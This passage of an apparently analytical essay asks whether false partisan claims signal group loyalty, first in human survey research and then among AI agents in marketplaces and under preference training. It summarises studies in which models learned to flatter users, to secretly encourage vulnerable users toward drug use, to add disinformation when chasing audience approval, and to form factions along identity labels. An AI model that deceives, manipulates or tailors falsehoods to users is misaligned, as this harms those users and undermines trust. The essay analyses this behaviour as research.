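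A list experiment gives people privacy instead. One group saw four statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus "I believe Barack Obama is a Muslim". Republicans agreed with 2.02 statements on average in the first group and 2.40 in the second, so about 37% of them must have agreed with the extra one. When Berinsky asked Republicans directly, 44% agreed. Democrats showed a similar difference, 8 points in the same direction, though they had no obvious partisan reason to say Obama was a Muslim. The 7-point difference among Republicans is therefore weak evidence that they were showing allegiance.

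Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election looks similar. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) tested whether people who endorsed the claim believed it, using appeals to honesty, a list experiment, chances to express related feelings, and bets on predictions that the claim had inspired. Nearly all of them seemed to believe it, although only about half were confident. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* describes a survey that questioned people eight times during and after that election, and also concludes that people believe the falsehoods they share.

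Such beliefs may still be weakly held. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) found that even people who call themselves 100% certain of a falsehood about climate change or vaccines often give a different answer later. Someone who changes their mind from one survey to the next is neither lying nor deeply committed, and their answers would be a poor way to show allegiance to a group.

These results count against the view that most people who repeat wild political claims are only pretending to believe them. The signalling theory is less affected because it allows for sincere belief.

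### What a shrinking gap can prove

When paying people for correct answers shrinks the gap between the parties' answers, the usual conclusion that some people were lying to show which team they belonged to rests on two shaky inferences. The first is that the smaller gap shows people were insincere, and the second is that they were insincere in order to signal allegiance.

The smaller gap need not mean that anyone was lying. People may look up the answer, think harder because of the money, or, as Levy points out, tell the researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* distinguishes insincere responding from congenial inference, in which people work out an answer on the spot from the things that come to mind, which favour their party. A Republican asked how inflation changed under Ronald Reagan may remember only that Reagan was a Republican, and guess that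 it fell. Malka and Adelman do not count such an answer as expressive responding if it is the person's best guess.

If people were simply weighing the pleasure of cheering against the reward, a bigger reward should make them more honest. Two experiments varied the amount, and neither gave convincing evidence of this.

Even the people who knowingly picked the wrong photograph may not have been signalling membership. They answered an online survey, and no fellow Trump supporter was going to see their individual answers and think better of them. In *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, Graham and Huber (2022) studied what people get out of answering by letting 3,813 respondents choose whether to answer five extra questions, which they described to some as a "National Poll" and to others as a "Test Survey". If people wanted an audience, the national poll should have been more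 attractive, but it wasn't. Of those who continued, 64% gave curiosity about the questions as a reason, and only 19% said they wanted to let other people know what they believe. Graham and Huber conclude that expressive answers come more from internal satisfaction than from a desire to be heard.

Some respondents may just want to annoy the researchers. *Too humble for words* suggests that Republicans may troll psychologists when a survey seems designed to make their side look stupid. The blogger Scott Alexander jokingly proposed a "lizardman constant" of about 4%, the share of people who will tell a pollster that lizardmen run the earth. Levy doubts that the share is constant and thinks it can be much higher for some questions.

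Other people may be answering a question they weren't asked. A diner who had terrible food and excellent service may call the service terrible if the waiter asks only about the service. Yair and Huber tested this idea with dating profiles. Democrats rated people less attractive if the profile said they were Republicans or Trump supporters, but this bias fell by about half when participants could express their political feelings about the person separately or knew they would soon be able to. Republicans showed no such bias. Similarly, Graham reports in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that people's answers about what is fact and what is opinion are less partisan than they first appear, though no more accurate. The Democrats in the dating experiment wanted to express a loyalty, which is closer to signalling than trolling is, but expressing it seems to have satisfied them without any reward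 from others.

A defender of the signalling theory can reply that people learn these habits in front of friends and keep them up when alone. That may well be true, but an anonymous survey can't show it. To test it, researchers would have to vary who is listening, and the payment experiments vary only how much money a wrong answer costs.

### Does the group reward the speaker?

Researchers have paid far less attention to whether members of a group treat a speaker better for making an absurd claim. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would introduce people to two members of their own party, one who makes a wild claim in the party's favour and one who makes a true statement that flatters the party just as much, and let them choose which one to trust with money.

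An experiment by Connors comes closest to answering this. In December 2020, Connors asked 939 partisans how a fellow member of their party would answer questions about the election if that person wanted to impress other members, or to disappoint them. As Malka and Adelman report, Republicans expected someone trying to impress Republicans to be more likely to claim widespread fraud and reject the result. Democrats expected someone trying to impress Democrats to be less likely to do either. So people know which answers please their own side. But the experiment measured only expectations, and didn't test whether a wilder claim would please more than a mild one. The answer Democrats expected to impress their party was true, so a true statement can evidently show allegiance too, provided the other side denies it.

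Better evidence that groups benefit from demanding sacrifices of their members comes from the anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler. They collected records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the sacrifices each one required, such as giving up alcohol, private possessions or contact with outsiders. The religious communes required more than twice as many as the secular ones. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

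The theory of costly signals predicts the first result but not the second. If a demand helps only by driving away people who aren't committed, it should help secular communes as well as religious ones. Perhaps members of religious communes accept a sacred rule without asking whether it is worth the trouble, while members of secular communes keep asking. If so, the effect of a demand depends on members' attitude to it as well as on how burdensome it is. The correlation among religious communes could also have other explanations. A commune full of devoted members can impose more rules, and one that survives for decades has more time to make them. Most of the rules restricted what people did, so the study provides little evidence about whether absurd statements can have the same effect.

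### Sincere belief, signal or make-believe

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what is in the speaker's head.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, thinks that people mostly believe what they say. He argues that someone whose friends all reject a claim has a lot to lose by accepting it, so they unconsciously handle the evidence in a way that protects their place in the group. Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* cites a finding by Kahan and colleagues that even people who are good with numbers misread data when the correct answer conflicts with their politics. Khanna and Sood tried paying people ten cents for correctly reading a table of this kind, which showed whether banning concealed handguns went with more crime or less. Among opponents of concealed handguns who saw unwelcome data, the money raised correct answers from 41% to 57%. Among supporters, it did not help,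 as 43% answered correctly without it and 40% with it. So a small payment can undo some of what looks like deeply biased reasoning, but apparently not all of it.

Funkhouser agrees that the beliefs are usually genuine but thinks showing loyalty is part of their function. His view is hard to distinguish from Kahan's in a survey, since on both views people answer sincerely and respond to social pressure. But if the belief is a signal, as Funkhouser thinks, people should hold it more openly and firmly where other members of their group can see it, and drop it more easily once nobody rewards it.

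Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, and Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher, think that the speaker often doesn't believe the claim. Mercier argues that people who profess outrageous views burn their bridges with other groups, which makes them more credible to the group they want to join. In Ganapini's version, speakers may not realise that they don't believe what they say. Levy notes that under both kinds of signalling theory, speakers should ignore evidence against the claim, but they should be expected to act on it only if they believe it. The Floridians who condemned mail-in voting and then voted by mail fit Mercier and Ganapini's view better.

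Levy warns, however, against treating every gap between words and conduct as a sign of disbelief. Christians bid more generously in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days, which may mean only that they act on their beliefs when something reminds them. A layperson may sincerely believe that God is three persons in one without knowing how that belief should affect their behaviour. Williams suggests that signalling beliefs should be oddly disconnected from behaviour, but such a disconnect is weak evidence of signalling unless the belief has an obvious practical consequence. For example, anyone who believed the story that senior Democrats were holding children captive ought to try to free the children.

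Levy proposes instead that some of the people who told such stories and did nothing began by playing a game. Conspiracy theories are fun because they offer puzzles to solve and let the player be a hero. A person starts by playing along, gets absorbed, and eventually forgets that it is a game. If they stop to ask whether they really think the election was stolen, they remember something defensible, such as that the authorities charged several people with illegal voting, and return to the bigger claim reassured. This can happen without anyone wanting to prove their loyalty, although a friendly community helps to keep the game going.

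The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses the term "vice signalling" for when people display their standing with their own side by deliberately violating the other side's standards. The display is meant to disgust outsiders, and it fails if it doesn't. This partly fits the earlier argument about costly signals, but trolls can send the same signal without giving anything up, because they enjoy causing outrage. A group that treats outrageous statements as proof of loyalty will therefore end up with members who are loyal to nobody. An offensive statement also doesn't have to be false, or even be a factual claim.

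None of these accounts has to cover every case. The photographs are good evidence that some people knowingly say false things to support their side. The rumours and the election claim suggest that sincere belief, often lightly held, is more common. This difference fits Williams's view that people need a plausible-sounding reason before they can believe something. As Joshi points out, someone offered a billion dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would probably fail. Plausible-sounding reasons are easier to find when the evidence is complicated and hard to check.

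### Which parts depend on being human

Much of this depends on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents. The survey evidence suggests that people profess beliefs for the pleasure of cheering for their side, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to enjoy that. Levy's account requires someone who can become absorbed in a game. Williams thinks that people often end up believing what they profess because pretending is uncomfortable, and Joshi adds that others are good at spotting liars. An agent that feels no such discomfort, and whose teammates see only its text, would have less reason to make its private answers match its public ones. It might therefore profess an absurd claim more readily than a person would and believe it less.

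People's answers also depend on what they lose by being wrong, and this is more likely to carry over to AI agents. Robbett and Matthews asked 627 partisans factual questions about politics. Some answered alone and earned $1 for each correct answer. Others voted in groups of 5 or 25 and earned the dollar only if the majority was right, so a single wrong vote usually cost nothing. When participants had no information to help them, the partisan gap was about 5% of the scale among people who answered alone and about 13% among voters. The voters may have been cheering for their party or taking less care, but either way their answers were more partisan when a mistake was unlikely to cost them money. This effect depends on how the payments work, and an agent in training could face the same arrangement if its reward depends on what its whole team gets right.

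## What a false statement costs an AI agent, and cheaper proofs of membership

In the earlier example, claiming that the software had never failed proved commitment because an opportunist would lose 15 outside jobs by saying it and a committed applicant would lose only 4, when membership was worth 10. A real AI agent could also lose other things by saying something absurd, such as training reward or success at its own task. But most of these losses would be about equal for both kinds of applicant, and at least one would probably be larger for the committed applicant.

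### What an agent can lose

Developers can penalise falsehood directly. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a training scheme in which a model gets 0 for declining to answer a question and −1 for answering it wrongly, which teaches it to admit ignorance. The penalty is the same whatever the speaker's intentions. If joining the team earns 10 points and the false sentence loses 1, committed and uncommitted applicants both gain 9 by saying it. Such a penalty could still work if committed applicants valued membership more, as in Carvalho's model of religious groups. But it would have to be larger than the value uncommitted applicants place on membership and smaller than the value committed ones do, and developers do not set penalties to help teams screen their applicants.

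The penalty also applies only during training. Once a model is in use, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed, so it loses no reward for a false statement. Training may leave the model reluctant to say false things, but if the same model runs both applicants, they are equally reluctant.

A false sentence might also harm the agent's later work, because it stays in the text that the model reads before each new reply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that looked up numbers and kept a running total. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. The result may not carry over from arithmetic to boasts about software, and agents that reason before they act may be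 unaffected. Any harm would fall on the wrong applicant, because the committed agent goes on working with the sentence in its logs and with teammates who may believe it, while the opportunist soon leaves and starts afresh.

An agent's standing with its operator doesn't distinguish loyal agents from disloyal ones either. An operator embarrassed by the false statement may rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the agent, whether or not it was loyal to the team. An operator who only wanted the agent to find a team may be delighted.

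The agent can still lose business from outside users and access to other partners, which an opportunist needs more than a committed applicant does. How much it has to lose depends on its record. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as a kind of capital, with the business an agent attracts depending on how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them. An agent with a new account has almost none of this capital, so it loses hardly anything by saying something absurd, and the statement is hardly any evidence of its loyalty.

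### Why the loss may never arrive

Outsiders can punish a speaker only if they can recognise it later. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that outsiders often can't recognise AI agents. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can swap any of these while keeping the name, or change the name and keep everything else. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on, including a lasting identity, memory of past dealings, and new identities that are hard to create, and they think language-model agents do not meet them.

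Gatta and colleagues' model helps show how much the price of a new identity matters. In it, an agent can work honestly and keep its reputation, or cheat once and restart from a worse position. Restarting has a direct cost, and the agent also loses business while it rebuilds its record. If these losses total r for an applicant, it can lose at most r by saying the false sentence, because it can abandon its old name if the loss would be greater. If membership is worth 10, the outcomes are as follows.

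| Cost of starting again (r) | Cost to a committed applicant | Cost to an opportunist | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 15 | Only the committed |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | Only the committed |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Everyone |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Everyone |

A false statement distinguishes members from impostors only if a new identity costs more than membership is worth, so it doesn't work on a marketplace where anyone can open an account for pennies.

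The opportunist may not need a new name. People who pretend have to keep track of their lies, as Williams points out, but an AI agent starts each conversation knowing only what its software puts in the prompt. If a client asks about the software tomorrow, the same agent can read the log and report a ten per cent failure rate, without any memory of having said otherwise. Unless the client can see what the agent told the team, the agent loses nothing by contradicting itself. This also means the false statement doesn't work as a commitment, because the agent still has all its alternatives. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) takes a similar view of promises, calling them "cheap talk" when they come from agents that can be started and terminated at will.

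Copying makes an absurd statement even weaker proof of loyalty, because an operator can have one copy of an agent flatter the team while another copy, under a different name, keeps serving the clients the statement would have offended. Outsiders could respond by holding the statement against every copy of the model. But according to an index that Hu and colleagues cite, most AI agents run on three families of models, so the blame would be spread over a vast number of agents that had said nothing, and the speaker's share would be tiny.

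It also isn't clear whether an agent treats a loss to its successor as its own. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put models in a simulated economy where they earned credits and shut down if they ran out. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 usually accepted its own shutdown if that gave 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompt otherwise described both identically, as duplicates of everything in its context. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour here changes easily with the framing, so the result is weak evidence of what any particular agent will do. But it does suggest that one shouldn't assume an agent will protect the reputation of whatever runs under its account next week.

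Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation can't discipline agents at all, partly because a model with fixed weights neither learns nor suffers from punishment. That seems too strong. The applicant doesn't have to care about losing clients, as long as someone who does care chooses its instructions or trains its next version. For example, an operator whose agent loses 15 jobs will notice the missing income.

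### What restores the cost

Persistent accounts raise r. A marketplace can check who is behind each account, ban offenders, or require a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, so a marketplace will want to limit them. The operator can still swap the model behind a persistent account. This matters a great deal to a team that wants to know what it is letting in, but it affects the cost of the sentence less, because clients who shun the account stop giving it jobs whichever model is behind it.

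Shared memory lets one client learn from another. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a system called Cairn, which gives each agent or service one standard identity so that ratings from separate observers can be combined. If the ratings covered what agents say as well as how they perform, a client could find out that an applicant it had never met lies about software.

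Public logs do this more directly, and they show a statement next to its later retraction. They work only if enough people read them. Suppose a share q of outside clients hear about the statement and refuse to hire the speaker. The opportunist loses 15q jobs on average, which exceeds the 10 it gains from membership only if q is above two-thirds. If half of the clients hear, it loses 7.5 jobs on average, so it still gains by making the statement.

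Publicity affects some models. When Perrault and Wilder told models that future partners would see a history of their decisions, GPT Sol 5.6 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became more generous with credits and with pleasant tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous to nearly everyone, hardly changed. But the experiment was about sharing, and an agent that becomes more generous in public may not become more truthful.

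In a marketplace with lasting accounts, pooled ratings and public logs, an absurd statement seriously harms the agent that makes it, as the signalling theory requires. But the team can also look up how the applicant treated its last three teams, which gives it less reason to ask for the absurd statement.

### Records and credentials

Agents do use records when they have them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI based their early decisions on a partner's reputation and their later ones mainly on how the partner played. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger, and it doesn't require the stranger to profess any belief.

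A record isn't always enough. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. In single rounds with nothing added, all the modern models cheated. The researchers then tried showing players their partners' histories, repeating the game with the same partner, letting players delegate their decision to a neutral mediator, and letting them sign contracts that moved payments between them. Contracts and mediation worked best. For the programming team, this suggests a contract under which a member that leaves early pays back its share of the budget. That would deter opportunists without requiring anyone to profess something absurd.

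Records can also mislead, because an opportunist can quickly do many small jobs honestly until somebody trusts it with a large one. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

Cryptographic credentials solve the narrower problem of recognising existing members. The team signs a certificate for each member with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge it. This identifies members as well as reciting a creed could, and outsiders think no worse of the holder. But a certificate shows only that the team admitted its holder, not that the same model is still running or what the model intends. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes adding fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, along with a record of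 who is liable for the agent. Even then, the team would not know whether a newcomer plans to stay.

### Model-family labels

The easiest proof of membership to give is a label such as "this agent runs on Gemma". It carries some information. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the developer was the best predictor of how often a model cooperated, with rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the information goes out of date. Over four generations of models, OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

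Agents respond to labels even when the labels carry no information. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families into two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other, they voted repeatedly on whom to remove. After each vote, every agent sent a message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family. Each configuration was run 50 times. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw true ones, and some saw labels shuffled so that every agent had a false one.

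Agents formed factions along labels in all 24 experiments where they saw labels and in none of the 12 where they didn't. The researchers scored the match between factions and labels from about 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect fit. With true labels, the score was 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. With false labels, it was 0.18 to 0.35 in the election and 0.55 to 0.69 in the removal game, so the agents mostly followed the labels rather than the models actually running. Factions still formed when colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names, and in one version of the removal game the score reached 0.95.

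The agents had little other information when choosing a leader, so they may have used the label just as a convenient way to coordinate, but it worked badly. Labelled groups took about 30% more rounds and used 55% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Factions also formed when the groups had to answer hard science questions with a known correct answer, and labelled groups of nine were about 9% less likely to answer correctly.

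### Similarity scores

A similarity score offers a different kind of reassurance, that the other agent thinks the way you do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

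But suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2p on average, and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if p is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% similar to theirs, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, and stopped cooperating at higher levels. The older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

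The researchers next told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some scores were attributed to tests of moral judgement or expert knowledge, and others to die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted the scores based on dice and coins, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. (GPT 5.4 mini was not cooperating to begin with.) Kundu and colleagues warn that a score with no real evidence behind it may work only as a "persuasive label".

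Models also judged similarity generously. Their answers on a very hard exam rarely agreed, so when the researchers computed similarity scores from those answers, the players nearly always defected and earned 1.02 each on average. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they earned 1.62. The extra trust raised earnings in that game because the other player was usually trusting too. An opportunist applying to join a team could exploit that trust, since an agent can reason exactly as the team does and still have instructions to leave with the budget.

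### Until impostors appear

If a team accepts a label that any agent can claim or a score that nobody checks, its members have no reason to lose clients by saying absurd things. An agent that can get a share of the budget by calling itself teal will do so. The signalling theory therefore predicts that agents that behave like those in these two studies will rarely profess positions that lose them clients.

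That can't last if agents benefit from false labels. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* ERC-8004 is a public system that gives each agent a lasting identity and lets clients post ratings. More than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by May 2026. The median cost of faking a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to five and a half cents, depending on the blockchain. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being fake identities working together. After the researchers removed those reviewers' ratings, the share of rated agents with no valid ratings left was 16% on one blockchain and 78% and 87% on the other two.

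A group with this problem needs a proof of membership that is harder to fake, but the proof doesn't have to be absurd. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 incident created identity badges after impostors began sending messages in their name. A badge that impostors can't copy keeps them out, and members lose almost nothing by using it.

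An absurd statement has an advantage mainly when a newcomer's record doesn't show whether it will stay with the team. Suppose an agent has served a thousand clients well under a name it can't easily replace, but has never belonged to a team. Its record is evidence of competence and honesty, but not of loyalty to a team. If it publicly claims that the software has never failed, and its clients hear about it, it damages a valuable reputation, but it also shows the team that it is willing to lie about software.

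## Training on the approval of users and audiences

An absurd claim can also directly raise or lower an agent's reward when people rate its answers. Suppose developers train a model on such ratings, and it sometimes answers political questions by saying that the candidate who lost the last election is still secretly president. Some of that candidate's supporters may like this answer, but most other people will not, so whether training makes the claim more common depends on who rates the answers.

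### When the claim pays

Let s be the share of raters who reward the claim, by an amount g. The rest punish it by h. If an answer that avoids the subject earns 0, the claim earns on average

sg − (1 − s)h

This is above 0 when s is greater than h/(g + h).

| Raters | s | g | h | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed pool | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Nearly all from one side | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
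| Nearly all from one side, with a few furious opponents | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | −0.05 |

Training discourages the claim in the mixed pool and encourages it when 95% of the raters are sympathetic. But even then, if the few opponents dislike the claim twenty times as much as the supporters like it, they cancel out the supporters' approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes a similar point about agreement with a user's false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training described earlier.) Raters may prefer the agreeable answer in most comparisons, but the learned reward can still favour correction on average if raters strongly prefer correction in a few of them.

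A mixed pool of raters therefore offers some protection against absurd partisan claims, but personalisation removes it. A company might train a version of its model for the readers of a partisan news site, which would push s towards 1. Even a single shared model can make the claim only to supporters if it can tell from the conversation which side a user is on. In a pool with 30% supporters, it then gets 1 from each supporter and 0 from the opponents, who never see the claim, for an average of +0.3 instead of −0.4.

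Models can learn to tailor their answers to the users who will reward them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, users asked political questions and all of them rewarded agreement, and the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. The researchers did not test whether a model would learn to do this only for a few partisans hidden among ordinary users, but nothing in the training method seems to rule that out.

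Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and can learn only what pleases annotators on average. But when people rate answers to their own questions, the questions may reveal their views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but did not test, that such ratings make models more sycophantic, because someone whose question contains a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it.

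Another obstacle is that a model rarely makes an absurd claim before training. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's idealised account, training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(βd), where d is the answer's advantage in reward and β is how hard training pushes the model away from its original behaviour. Suppose the model makes the claim once in 10,000 answers and d is 0.9. With lighter training (β = 5), the odds rise about 90-fold, but the claim still appears in less than 1% of answers. With heavier training (β = 10), the odds rise about 8,000-fold, and the claim appears in about 45%. Real training uses a limited number of sampled answers, though, and the claim might never appear among them.

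### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience's approval. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write product advertisements, campaign messages for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred.

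The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learned to produce the message the majority had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback (TFB), it also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the messages. Each trained model then competed against its original version on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

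In the table below, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The false claims figure is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting the product (in the sales task) or for disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Training | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | RFT | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
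| Sales | Qwen | TFB | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | RFT | 6.26 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Sales | Llama | TFB | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | RFT | 2.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 |
| Elections | Qwen | TFB | 3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | RFT | 4.16 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections | Llama | TFB | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | RFT | 5.44 | 1.66 | 3.97 |
| Social media | Qwen | TFB | 7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
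| Social media | Llama | RFT | 2.82 | 7.78 | 6.64 |
| Social media | Llama | TFB | 2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

False claims became more common in ten of the twelve runs, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. They remained fairly rare. Even after the largest relative increase, 188.6%, only 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation, up from 1.66%. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, although the audience liked them more.

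The paper's abstract is misleading on this point because it pairs some gains with harms from different runs. It puts a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama with RFT, next to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with TFB. Deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the Llama run with RFT. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama with TFB, with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric, from Qwen with RFT, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with TFB: a gain of 7.5 points, the 188.6% rise in disinformation, and a 16.3% rise in encouragement of unsafe behaviour, from 1.60% of posts to 1.86%.

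El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members had traits such as age, sex and income but no biography. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both methods, populist rhetoric rose by 19% and misrepresentation in sales by 18%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Social media disinformation rose by 9% on average, but only because it rose by 77% for Qwen with TFB; it fell in the other three runs.

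Simulated audiences may have different tastes from real ones, but the gain also appeared in the one test with real people. They preferred product descriptions from Llama with TFB to those from the original model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The rise in populist rhetoric is the result most relevant to group loyalty. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording names an enemy, as a partisan might, but it isn't an absurd factual claim. The quoted false claims aren't absurd either. One advertisement said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post gave a death toll of 80 where the article had at least 78. Readers would not notice anything odd about these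 claims, so they could not take them as signs of loyalty. The audience was also poorly suited to eliciting such signs, because a message had to please more of the 20 varied people than its competitor did, which favours claims with broad appeal over claims that only one side would accept.

### How far real raters reward agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite reports that attribute such failures to giving too much weight to short-term approval. A common explanation of sycophancy is that human raters like models that agree with them.

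The evidence for this is mixed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

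Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human choices in three datasets of paired answers. They measured how often people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries to capture a diversity of values.

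Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right and the response should have agreed. It is more worrying when the user was wrong, and in those cases the results differed between datasets. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that s, g and h vary a lot between pools of raters. The study did not separate raters by political side, so it doesn't show what any of these values would be for a partisan claim. It also didn't train models on the three datasets to see what the models would learn.

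Developers sometimes replace human raters with a model that scores answers against written criteria, which can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

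### Knowing who the user is

To make an absurd claim only to supporters, a model has to use what it knows about the user. Current models already use such information without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questionable claims, each written to suit a fictional user. When a one-paragraph profile of that user came just before the claim, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the models were responding to how well the claim suited the user.

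They could have been responding to the opinions in the claim as well as to the person. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. This helps distinguish sycophancy, which follows the listener's opinion, from an affiliation signal, which follows the group's position.

In one study, 13 models commented on 450 short news items about American policy, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts only described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives", some only included a first-person opinion, some did both, and some did neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, rated how far left or right each answer leaned on a scale from −10 to +10.

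All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with the user's political type, even when the user stated no opinion. The size of this shift poorly predicted how a model would respond to a stated opinion. The table gives the difference between each model's shift for right-leaning users or opinions and its shift for left-leaning ones.

| Model | Political type only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
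| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
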